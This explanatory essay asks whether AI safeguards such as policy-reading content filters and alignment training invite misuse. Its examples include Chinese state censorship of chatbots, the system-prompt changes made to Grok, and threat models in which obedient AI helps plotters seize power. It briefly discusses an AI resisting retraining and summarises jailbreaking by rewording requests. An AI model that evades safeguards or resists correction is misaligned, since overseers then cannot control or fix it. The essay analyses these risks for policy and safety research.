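# Do widely adopted AI safety tools create incentives for their own misuse?

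## What the question asks

An AI safeguard is a technical method or tool for reducing the harm that an AI system can do. One of the most common is the content filter, a program that checks what people ask a chatbot and what it answers, and blocks anything on a list of forbidden subjects. The filter hinders someone trying to build a bomb if the list includes instructions for making weapons, but the same program becomes a tool for censorship if the list includes criticism of the government. Ball and Hackemann (2026) observe in *Position* that the methods which now keep language models from giving out bomb-making instructions can withhold historical facts or political opinions by the same technical means.

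Some existing lists of harmful content already include both weapons and politics. Qwen3Guard, a free filter from the Chinese company Alibaba, works in 119 languages and dialects and sorts harmful text into nine categories. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), one category covers advice on making weapons and another covers "Politically Sensitive Topics". *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a newer open filter, includes politically sensitive content among its 29 policies on harmful content, alongside fraud and disinformation. Neither list is evidence that anyone uses these filters to censor. The Qwen category covers only the deliberate spread of demonstrable falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. That is well short of a ban on criticism, but someone still has to decide which claims about a government are false.

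The question is whether the wide adoption of a safety tool gives someone a reason to do harm that they would not otherwise have had. This is a stronger claim than that the tool can be misused, which is true of nearly any tool. Judging it requires knowing what the main safety tools do, how their success might undermine their purpose, and what would have happened without them.

### What the tools do

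Alignment means making an AI system behave as some person or group intends, whether or not those intentions are good. Under the glossary definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the intentions can be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Developers usually align models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and they then adjust the first model until its answers earn high predicted scores. Some newer methods replace the raters with a written set of principles. Whoever controls the raters or the principles therefore controls how the model behaves.

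An aligned system is not necessarily safe. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticises developers for treating a system as safe because it meets their intent. Software that tracks dissidents exactly as its owner wishes is aligned but unsafe for the dissidents.

Content filters screen a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. Traditionally, developers build one by labeling thousands of examples as safe or unsafe and training a classifier, a program that sorts text, to reproduce the labels. If they change what counts as unsafe, they need new examples and new training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a quicker method, in which developers define the permitted and restricted categories in ordinary language, generate the training examples from that text, and edit the text when a new threat appears. OpenAI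 has since removed the need for retraining with a filter that reads a policy written by the user alongside the text it is judging (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025).

A safety evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do, how easily attackers can break it, or what effects it may have. Testers might check whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, or ask a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to get past its filters. The test changes what other people believe about the model but not the model itself. It can therefore produce a safety signal, which is anything that indicates to others that a system is safe, such as a certificate, an audit report, or a badge on a website.

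Verification tools let an outsider check what an AI system, its developer or its hardware is doing. Suppose two rival states agree that nobody may deploy a powerful model widely before it has passed certain tests. Each will want proof that the other tested the model it actually runs and has no hidden data centre running a different one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to get such proof: security features in AI chips, taps on data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of the technical methods. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose secrets, hinder innovation and centralise power.

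### Four effects

*Repurposing* means using a safeguard's own function for an aim its makers would reject. For example, a ministry could load a list of unwelcome opinions into a filter that engineers built to block weapons advice, and the filter, working as designed, would block those opinions.

*False assurance* is trust that a system gains from a safety signal but does not deserve. For example, a company might pass an audit with one version of its model, then display the certificate on the next version, which nobody has tested.

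A *shared target* is a safeguard whose wide use makes a weakness in it more valuable to an attacker. For example, a criminal group might spend months looking for a phrase that defeats one filter because thousands of products use that filter.

*Risk compensation* is taking more risk because an activity has become, or seems, safer. For example, a hospital might add a monitoring program to its AI system and then let the system prescribe drugs without a doctor's review.

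Repurposing, false assurance and attacks on a shared target all involve misuse. In false assurance, the misuse is obtaining or displaying a certificate to gain trust that the system has not earned; people who trust a certificate through honest error are not misusing it. Risk compensation can happen without misuse. The hospital's managers use the protected system more riskily, but they may be honest and careful, and they may even be right to do so if patients gain more from quick prescriptions than they lose to the extra errors.

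The hospital has raised its exposure, meaning how capable a system is, how widely people use it and how much it may do unsupervised. The offset is the share of a safety gain that greater exposure cancels. In an invented example, an AI system causes 10 accidents per million uses and is used 10 million times a year, so it causes 100 accidents a year. A safeguard then halves the accident rate. If use stays the same, accidents fall to 50 a year. If use grows to 15 million, there are 75 accidents and half the gain is lost. At 20 million uses there are 100 accidents again, a full offset, and at 25 million there are 125, more than before the safeguard. Later sections cover formal models of when each outcome should occur.

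"Misuse" also needs a boundary, since people disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins, and every form of alignment suppresses or alters some output. Ball and Hackemann deliberately define it narrowly, as use that violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or that serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest the decision. This definition covers more than uses the makers would reject, because it includes a company that builds a safeguard and then changes it to suit its owner's politics.

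### What falls outside

A safeguard that simply fails is a different problem. Users can still get harmful answers out of many models by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps, which researchers call jailbreaking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. These attackers want the harmful answer, and would get it more easily without the safeguard. Such failures are relevant to the shared-target effect only to the extent that wide adoption draws more effort to one safeguard than attackers would have spent on the same products with separate defences.

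Safety research can also make models more capable. Human feedback trains a model to be helpful as well as harmless, and a more helpful model may also be more useful to a criminal. This harm comes directly from the technique, whereas in risk compensation it comes from a decision that the safeguard leads someone to make, such as releasing a stronger model or withdrawing a human supervisor. A single technique can have both effects, and evidence for one is easy to present as evidence for the other.

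### When an incentive is new

An actor with a choice of means will misuse a safeguard when

B − C > A

where B is the benefit the actor expects, C is the cost (money, effort, the chance of getting caught) and A is what the best other means would yield after its own costs. Doing nothing counts among the other means. The new incentive is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. If some other tool would have done the same work at the same cost, that amount is zero, and the safeguard has created no incentive however ugly the misuse may be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies similar reasoning to the release of models under the name of marginal risk: the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

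| Effect | Benefit to the actor | Main cost | Best other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repurposing | Control over what people read or do | Adapting and running the tool | A ban, human censors, a purpose-built filter |
| False assurance | Trust from customers or regulators | Getting the signal without the safety | Advertising, or making the system safe |
| Shared target | Access to every product behind one safeguard | Finding the weakness | Attacking products one at a time |
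| Risk compensation (no misuse needed) | More use, speed or capability | Accidents that the actor expects to pay for | Leaving exposure where it was |

Wide adoption can raise B. A censor who controls a filter gains more when it screens answers for ten million people than for ten thousand. Ball and Hackemann cite a six-country survey in which the share of respondents using generative AI weekly rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025, with information-seeking as the most common use. The increase is suggestive, but it measures AI use in general, and growth in AI use raises the value of every means of controlling AI, including bans. The test depends on how many people the particular safeguard affects and how much further it reaches than the alternatives.

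Adoption can also lower C, because popular tools come ready-made. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* tells developers that they can test a new policy at once, without retraining. The larger version fits on a single H100, a data-centre chip, according to the model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. Anyone may download and modify the filter under a permissive licence, though OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) adds that a usage policy applies. Large-scale censorship would still be expensive. OpenAI concedes that the filter is slow and expensive to run over all the content on a platform, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better. A rich state could pay for those examples, so a free filter may save it little. The saving probably matters more to a small state or a single company.

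The test is harder to apply when several similar tools are available. If OpenAI withdrew its filter, a censor could switch to another free one, so by this test neither filter alone would have created much of an incentive, though the two together might have. Anyone making the comparison therefore has to specify whether the imagined world lacks one product, one method, or the whole practice of publishing such tools.

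### Two hard cases

Ball and Hackemann themselves raise the objection that a government bent on censorship can simply ban a model, as China has done with Western ones. But a filter can still add an incentive. Suppose a government values a foreign model at 10 for its economy and puts the political harm from uncensored answers at 12. Allowing the unfiltered model yields −2, and banning it yields 0. A filter that reduces the political harm to 2 and costs 1 yields 7, because the government keeps the economic benefit it would lose with a ban. The objection shows that censorship would have happened anyway, but it doesn't show that the safeguard gave the government no new reason to misuse it.

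It is less clear whether the citizens are worse off. Under the ban they would have had no model at all. A filtered one may still answer their questions about medicine or tax, but it may also slant its answers. If the political damage from uncensored answers were only 8 and everything else stayed the same, letting the model in unfiltered would yield 2, so the government would have tolerated it had there been no filter. The new incentive would be smaller, at 5, but the harm to citizens would be much clearer, because a filtered model would replace an unfiltered one. An actor can therefore have a large incentive to misuse a tool even when the harm to everyone else is small or doubtful.

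The other case is a firm that would have deployed its model even without the safeguard. If it releases the same model on the same day, to the same users and with the same supervision, there is no risk compensation and the public keeps the whole safety gain. The outcome is different if the firm would have waited for the safeguard. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai calls a safety problem legible when company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and assumes that they are unlikely to allow deployment while they can see that such a problem is unsolved. Dai argues that solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the problems that leaders cannot see.

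The argument depends on whether leaders really would wait. Several companies have said in writing that they would. Amazon's safety framework, for instance, rules out public deployment of a model with certain dangerous capabilities unless the company first adds suitable protections. But a firm under pressure from rivals might release anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have so far done little to check whether companies comply with their frameworks, and cites a study in which companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. A written condition is therefore weak evidence of what a firm would have done without the safeguard. Even if a firm would have launched on the same day regardless, it may let the model send payments or run code unsupervised once it has the safeguard, and that part of the added risk counts as compensation.

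## Alignment methods used for censorship and manipulation

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, a position paper by Ball and Hackemann, makes the fullest case that safety methods help censors. It supports its argument with examples and includes no experiment of its own.

Neither the definition of alignment nor its methods specify whose intentions a model should serve. To train a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, a developer needs examples of such requests paired with refusals. If someone replaces the requests with questions about a massacre that the government denies, the same training teaches the model to refuse those questions.

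Whoever sets the target of an alignment method decides how the model behaves. Ball and Hackemann name two kinds of actor that can do this at scale: governments, which can compel companies by law, and the companies that train large models, which can act directly. Ball and Hackemann mostly set aside smaller firms that adapt other people's models, because these firms have less money and reach.

Some argue that better alignment methods also improve censorship, because a technique that produces more accurate classifiers for weapons should also produce more accurate classifiers for dissent. This assumes that the censor loses something by blocking harmless material. A censor who doesn't mind blocking it can use a crude list of forbidden words, and gains little from a more accurate classifier.

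### Three places to intervene

Developers can shape a model's answers before, during and after the training that turns it into a chatbot. Beforehand, they filter the text the model will learn from, using lists of words and websites or classifiers that recognise particular kinds of content. If they remove every page about an event, the model cannot describe it unless someone supplies the facts later. But to do this, a censor must control the whole training process and pay to train the model from scratch.

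Developers adjust a model using people's ratings or written principles. A censor could recruit sympathetic raters and tell them which answers to favor. Rewriting the principles would take less work. The changes become part of the model, though further training can remove them and skilled users can often get around them.

At run time, when people are using the model, the developer can place hidden instructions (a system prompt) before each conversation or use a classifier to block certain answers. Whoever runs the service can change a system prompt instantly and at almost no cost. Neither method removes knowledge from the model, so the effect lasts only as long as the instruction or filter stays in place. Ball and Hackemann compare the three stages as follows.

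| | Filtering training data | Training on ratings or principles | Run-time controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The initial training process | The model's weights | The running service |
| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

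These entries are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. They imply that a company with its own model can intervene wherever it likes, while a government without one has to work through a company.

Censorship can also affect a model without anyone misusing a safeguard, because developers train models on web text, some of which has been censored. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports evidence of such bias in every model evaluated, using a Chinese-language classifier that distinguished sanitised from unsanitised text with 91% accuracy. Fortune (2026) describes research suggesting that China's information controls also affect models from American companies, but notes that none of it shows deliberate manipulation by Beijing. Ball and Hackemann include censorship through training data in their account. The harm is real, but it is weak evidence that alignment methods are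 a tool for censorship, since it comes from the training data.

### A borderline case

Ball and Hackemann use two criteria for misuse: whether a practice violates human rights, and whether it serves a powerful few at the expense of users who cannot see or contest the decision. Hate-speech law is a useful test of these criteria. Suppose a parliament bans incitement against ethnic minorities, and a company trains its chatbot to refuse requests for such material. The refusal limits expression, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects, but the declaration also permits legal limits that secure the rights of others. The ban is public and people can challenge it in court, so the refusal is not clearly misuse under either criterion.

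Prosecutors might instead use the same ban mainly against members of a minority who complain about their treatment, and the company might update its filter to match. This use looks like a violation of human rights, even though the technique is the same and the policy may still be headed "ethnic hatred". To tell the two situations apart, an investigator would need to know what the filter blocks in practice and whether the courts are independent. Ball and Hackemann accept that such judgments depend partly on the background of the person making them.

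Their criterion about private interests has a different weakness. Most users cannot see the detailed safety rules of any commercial model, so nearly all models would fail on secrecy alone. The criterion is informative only with evidence that users also lose something for the owner's benefit.

### China's rules and test questions

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image, according to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). Services that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according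 to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report on AI compliance in China. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that companies must prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe. Companies must also submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

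The published national standard sets much lower minimums. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since November 2025, requires a company to have 2,000 test questions and 500 that the model must refuse. The 500 must include at least 20 on each of 17 risks. Only three plainly concern protecting the state (subversion, national security and image, and separatism or social instability), so 60 questions on them would meet the minimum. The claim that half the refusals are political therefore rests on the newspaper's unnamed sources. Both accounts could be accurate, since the regulator may ask for more than the standard requires, or may have changed its demands since 2024.

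The standard is stronger evidence than the press figures that censorship and ordinary safety work use the same methods. It covers every stage in Ball and Hackemann's table, requiring companies to filter training data, make the safety of answers a main measure of quality during training, and screen user input with keywords or classifiers. Its list of risks includes subversion as well as ethnic hatred, sex discrimination, invasion of privacy and the disclosure of trade secrets. A government institute's "AI Safety Benchmark" has a similar mixture. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes it as 400,000 Chinese prompts on topics including users' psychological well-being, privacy and political correctness.

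The regulator also wants these filters to be accurate. It reported that during a 2025 enforcement campaign, companies including 360, a Chinese security firm, had improved how accurately their models blocked "politically sensitive and pornographic content" (Pan and Xu's translation). The national standard requires a further 500 questions that a model must *not* refuse, on subjects including China's political system, history and ethnic groups. According to a guide by Tech Jack Solutions, a model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. It would be hard to meet both requirements with a list of forbidden words, because a schoolchild's question about the constitution and a dissident's may use the same vocabulary, so on paper China's censors benefit from better classifiers.

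It is uncertain how strictly officials apply the standard. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated it, doubts that the government can enforce the more stringent measures in such a competitive industry. The approval process also seems opaque. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a press report in which someone who had been through the process described "a bit of guessing and adjusting" over several months. A company that doesn't know why it failed has good reason to block more than the rules require.

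### What the models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in up to 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five between 0% and 2.8%. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. A model may invent an answer like this because it knows too little, so a single false answer doesn't prove manipulation, but it misleads the user either way.

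The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general tendency to refuse cannot explain the gap on sensitive ones. Language cannot explain it either, because the difference between Chinese and other models was larger than the difference between each model's refusals in Chinese and in English. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect, had the lowest refusal rate among the Chinese models, at 10%. This suggests that the rules made a difference, but ChatGLM also came out of a university, which might explain its low rate. Pan and Xu say that their study cannot establish the cause.

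In a more recent experiment, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, nonviolent political activities, changing only whether the request named a place in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about foreign democracies and 28.5% of those about invented places. Kimi, for example, gave practical advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it declined and directed the user to official channels.

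The refusals also followed a pattern known from Chinese social media, where censors have tended to suppress calls for collective action more than criticism. The Chinese models refused 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion and 60% of those that involved organising people. They refused 54% of the time even when the request was to organise in support of the government. This is hard to explain as general caution about harmful content.

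It is easier to show that the refusals are political than to identify who or what caused them. American models in the same experiment refused 23% of requests about China and none about other countries, although no Chinese regulator supervises them. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese and American models on openly harmful requests, such as help with rigging an election, and found that the Chinese models' extra reluctance on political subjects was not statistically significant. That result doesn't contradict Pan and Xu, who mostly asked factual questions that an American developer has no reason to block.

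Overall refusal rates can hide censorship of particular subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked several models between July and September 2025 using material from Wikipedia. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused more often (3.9%) than DeepSeek did in either English (2.5%) or Chinese (2.7%). DeepSeek differed in the subjects it refused, which included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

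Liu and colleagues' results also complicate the claim that better methods make better censors. The Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, more than the theory of selective censorship predicts. Yet when the researchers asked the models to classify such requests, the three that always complied classified them as harmless to public order, meaning that they did not mobilise anyone, 95% of the time. The models could already draw the distinction, so a better classifier will not reduce excessive blocking if developers block too much because they fear the regulator.

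### The changes to Grok

Ball and Hackemann's main example of a private owner is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Citing press reports, they say Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary gender, and that the model's tone then shifted. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. That July, xAI instructed it to be more "politically incorrect". Ball and Hackemann report that this instruction and some of xAI's other changes also led Grok to give antisemitic answers, praise Hitler and deny the Holocaust's death toll. xAI apparently made the changes through the system prompt, the control in the table that requires the fewest resources.

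The South African episode is weaker evidence of Musk's intentions than Ball and Hackemann suggest. They write that the company purposely realigned the model to promote his agenda, but the headline of a New York Times article they cite attributes the change to an employee. The July instruction is better evidence of a deliberate political change, although they treat the antisemitic answers as a side effect.

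Both episodes show that a company can change what millions of people read by editing a few sentences. It is harder to blame a safety tool for this, because developers also use system prompts to set a chatbot's tone or tell it today's date, and would have them even if nobody had ever worked on AI safety. The July instruction also loosened the model's restraints, whereas a censor would tighten them. Grok therefore supports the claim that whoever sets a model's target decides the result, but does little to show that safeguards give that person a new reason to interfere.

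### Filters that enforce any policy

Of all safeguards, filters that apply a policy written by the user, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, come closest to having no built-in purpose. OpenAI's example users are a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews, neither of which has much to do with AI safety. Vinay Rao, chief technology officer of ROOST, a group that helped prepare the release, described the design as "bring your own policies and definitions of harm".

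Using such a filter takes little skill. Triton AI's *Safety and security*, a guide for developers at the University of California, San Diego, gives an example policy that forbids requests for passwords and secret keys in a few lines of plain English. Someone could rewrite one sentence to forbid criticism of a minister. Other developers besides OpenAI supply such filters. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for them, also includes DynaGuard, which checks text against a numbered list of rules, and *CourtGuard* (2026) presents another system that can switch policies without retraining.

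The design would suit the Chinese rules because the national standard calls for weekly keyword updates and a written policy is quick to edit. The computing it requires is a larger obstacle. In some recent launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning. It limits this use by having small, fast classifiers pick out the texts that need closer reading. A censor could do the same with its existing keyword list.

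This shows only what someone could do. None of these works documents a government using a policy-reading filter to censor. OpenAI released its filter in October 2025, more than two years after the Chinese rules took effect, so the refusals that Pan and Xu measured in 2023 and early 2025 cannot have depended on it. The filter's flexibility can also spread control as well as concentrate it, because a small forum can write its own rules when it might otherwise have had to accept those of a large company.

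### Whether censors need these methods

Banning a model outright does not remove a government's incentive to filter if it also wants the economic benefits of AI, as the earlier example with invented numbers showed. China seems to be in that position. It began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023 and then approved hundreds of domestic services. According to a Wall Street Journal article reposted in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, officials fear that too much regulation would leave the country in the second tier of the AI race.

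But a ban is only one of the alternatives. Without modern alignment methods, a ministry could still have censored by combining keyword lists with human reviewers and punishing companies for whatever got through, though it would have blocked more harmless material and missed more of what it wanted to stop. Google and other companies had already censored their products for the Chinese market by 2008, long before anyone aligned a chatbot. Chinese authorities still remove material after people have published it, including 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content in one three-month campaign.

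Courts are an obstacle to this kind of misuse in some countries. Ball and Hackemann expect the American constitution to prevent the government from ordering companies to censor their models, and they point to European laws against manipulative AI. These protections need independent judges and a state able to enforce them against foreign companies. They also work better against governments than against a model's owners, since the First Amendment may protect a company that slants its own model. And a government can press companies without issuing an order, as the Trump administration has done over diversity and inclusion. Legal protections are therefore strongest against formal state censorship in democracies, and they offer little protection against an episode like Grok's.

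Another reason for doubt is that the restrictions are easy to evade. Liu and colleagues used an automated search to reword requests that Chinese models had refused in English, with up to 64 attempts for each, and obtained the forbidden help in 74.5% of cases, though they describe these results as preliminary. But most people do not make that many attempts, and censorship can work by making information tiresome to find. Pan and Xu argue that it does most damage to people who ask a chatbot for basic facts and don't suspect that anything is missing. Evasion is harder still when the user doesn't notice a refusal. In Chinese, 23% of the models' answers to political requests changed the subject or offered only heavily qualified help, compared with 2% in English.

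Better methods could help a censor most by fixing this weakness. Claude and Gemini, two American models, also refused many requests in the rewording test but gave way much less often than the Chinese models did. The techniques that keep a model from discussing nerve gas under pressure would presumably also keep it from discussing a protest. Ball and Hackemann mention the libertarian view that jailbreaks help protect freedom, much as private networks let people get around internet censorship. Stronger safeguards would take that protection away from both dissidents and criminals.

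The evidence suggests that AI safeguards give China a cheaper and more selective way to carry out censorship it already practiced. Pan and Xu describe the AI rules as an extension of existing censorship, under which the state has long made companies police their own platforms. Chatbots did give the state something new to control. As Liu and colleagues point out, a model's refusals affect private tasks such as drafting and translating, which the moderation of published posts never affected. But chatbots created that opportunity. Safeguards add only what they achieve beyond keyword lists, human reviewers and bans, and neither study measures that difference.

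A new incentive is more plausible where a government could not afford China's methods and would otherwise have to choose between banning a model and tolerating it. Ball and Hackemann list reports of state intervention, or of models built to suit the government's politics, in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran. These reports show that there is demand for such control. To show that safety tools created some of that demand, researchers would need a case in which a government began or extended censorship because a ready-made safeguard became available.

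## Whether better alignment makes misuse easier

Besides censorship, a more capable controllable AI system could carry out a cyberattack for its owner or help the owner seize a government. Two easily confused arguments link progress in alignment to such harms. The first is that an AI working as intended, which reliably does what its controller wants, will do so for a malicious controller too. The second is that an attacker may find it easier to push a model from good behaviour to bad if the model separates the two more cleanly.

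The two problems call for different remedies. If nobody could alter a model after its release, attackers could no longer reverse its alignment, but a dictator who had commissioned the model to his own specification would still have one that did what he wanted.

### A reliable system in the wrong hands

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose goals differ from those its makers intended might take power from humanity, because power helps with almost any goal. By AGI they mean a hypothetical AI that is much better than humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work. Aligning it would reduce that danger, but the people in control of an aligned AGI could then use it to dominate everyone else.

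Their argument about misuse rests on three premises:

1. Some of the people who control a powerful AI, or who can gain control of it, will have malicious aims.
2. They can carry out an ambitious plan only if the AI reliably follows their wishes.
3. Alignment techniques give whoever applies them a degree of control that they would otherwise lack.

Some controllers will very likely be malicious. States already try to misuse commercial models, and a government could coerce the engineers who build one. A malicious controller plausibly needs a reliable AI, since one that abandons a plan halfway or pursues some aim of its own would be of little use. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a very powerful system might do enormous harm in a single act, even if its controller could not rely on it for a longer plan.

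In 2022, Anthropic researchers introduced constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on written principles. They acknowledged that it lowers the barrier to training models that behave as their creators intend, and so makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that misuse is a danger by definition, because a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want and so will help them dominate others if they ask. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on whose goals the AI serves. If it serves a limited group, members can use it against outsiders, whose interests it ignores. But if the group includes every being whose interests matter morally, there are no outsiders, and the argument from definition fails.

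Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough not to seize power itself, but too unreliable to help anyone else do so. Alignment can also be static or dynamic. Suppose an AI adopts its owner's goals in 2030, and the owner becomes a tyrant in 2035. A dynamically aligned AI would adopt the owner's new goals, while a statically aligned one would keep pursuing the 2030 goals, so the owner could not rely on it to help with the new plans. Static alignment makes misuse harder, but the AI would also keep pursuing the old goals if the owner's goals had changed for the better.

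Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some approaches to alignment need not raise the risk of misuse. They suggest research on AI that follows learned rules of thumb instead of planning, on goals with built-in limits ("have fun tonight" rather than "maximize pleasure"), and on alignment with a very broad group.

These suggestions show that it is possible in principle to reduce one risk without increasing the other. But an AI that couldn't plan would be much less useful, so companies would have little reason to build one. Aligning an AI with everybody gives little protection if a later owner can retrain it, because the techniques that gave it inclusive goals can also be used to replace them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this last point, which is one reason they find the trade-off at least as plausible in practice as in theory.

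### Which techniques add to the risk

Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Researchers find the pattern that goes with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. The technique can therefore make a model more dishonest as well as more honest. It requires access to the model's internals, so with most commercial models only the developer can use it. Anyone can use it if the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves).

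Learning from feedback, which includes training on people's ratings and on written principles, makes models more helpful and honest. These traits also help people looking for hazardous information, and training for harmlessness counters this only as long as it keeps working. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that a model without the helpfulness training would arguably be much less dangerous, even if nobody had trained it to be harmless.

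Corrigibility means that a system accepts correction from outside. Safety researchers want it because people will make mistakes when they build AI and will need to fix them. But anyone who can correct the system can also give it a new goal, including a catastrophic one.

Robustness researchers try to keep a system's behaviour stable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. Their work does not determine the system's goals, so it has no direct path to misuse, and it would make a model harder to trick. The indirect danger is that it could also make badly chosen goals harder to change.

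| Technique | What it does | Effect on misuse risk, according to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung |
|---|---|---|
| Representation engineering | Strengthens or weakens a trait inside the model | Raises it, mainly through developers and anyone who holds the weights |
| Learning from feedback | Trains the model on ratings or principles | Raises it through helpfulness and honesty; harmlessness training is a counterweight |
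| Corrigibility | Keeps the system open to outside correction | Raises it, because correction can serve any goal |
| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable under pressure | No direct path to misuse; may lower it |
| AI control | Limits the damage from an AI that may be working against its operators | Promising, but hard to apply without other drawbacks |

These are judgments about a handful of techniques, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative". The evidence they cite on biological weapons is mixed. Two 2024 studies found that people with a language model did not plan attacks significantly better than people with only the internet, but safety reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 gave signs that newer models do help. Comparing people with and without a model measures what the model can do, but to find out how much of the help comes from alignment,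 researchers would have to compare versions of one model with and without alignment training.

Even if better alignment makes misuse easier, that would not by itself be a reason to give up on alignment. In an invented example, alignment lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 4% and raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 1% to 3%. The added misuse risk offsets a third of the gain, but the total risk still falls from 11% to 7%. With other numbers the total could rise, and nobody knows the real ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say only that alignment techniques may be worth using even if they inevitably make misuse more likely.

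### Seizing power with fewer people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, apply similar reasoning to coups. A leader who wants to seize power, or keep it illegally, has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. If obedient AI systems could do the same work, the leader would need far fewer people, and an important check on power would disappear.

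A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how strong the check could be. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each has a 1% chance of exposing it, and a single exposure stops it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If obedient AI replaces 990 of these people, the chance rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The real difference would be smaller, because real plots can survive a few refusals and people influence one another. But replacing people with obedient AI would still make exposure less likely, as long as each extra participant adds some risk.

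The risk of misuse depends on an AI's alignment as well as its capability. A plotter who has replaced most human helpers with AI has few people left to restrain the AI if it starts to pursue its own goals. That danger might deter a cautious plotter from using an unreliable AI, and better alignment would remove the deterrent.

### Who decides what the AI refuses

Now imagine two versions of the AI workforce in this plot, each working with the ten remaining human plotters. One obeys its owner in everything. The other obeys most orders but refuses 95% of the time when told to help cancel an election. The plot has a 90% chance of going ahead with the first version and a less than 5% chance with the second.

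An AI's refusal has to be much more dependable than any one person's. A thousand people can stop a plot even if each is very unlikely to speak up, because they decide separately. Copies of one model will tend to decide alike, so 990 copies may in effect make a single decision. If there were only a 1% chance that they refused, the AI workforce would be hardly more of an obstacle than one more human plotter.

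The protection also depends on who sets the refusals. If the owner sets them, the owner can delete any that get in the way, and the second version becomes the first. If the developer sets them, they are a real obstacle to a plotter in government, who would need the developer's help to remove them, but not to a plotter who runs the developer. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe, GPT-4 resisted harmful requests even from its designers, but the designers could still have retrained it.

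Laws requiring AI systems to refuse certain requests would restrain companies but not a leader who can change the law, and a state can use such laws for censorship. It might be better to require the developer, a regulator and a court to all agree before any change to what the AI refuses takes effect. A plotter would then need many people's cooperation again, though not that of the soldiers and clerks the AI replaced.

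An AI that refuses too much is also dangerous. If it resists retraining, its makers cannot fix a mistake in its goals, which is the situation corrigibility is meant to prevent. An AI can refuse to help with a coup and still let its makers change it through an agreed procedure. This keeps mistakes fixable, but protection against misuse then depends on whoever runs the procedure.

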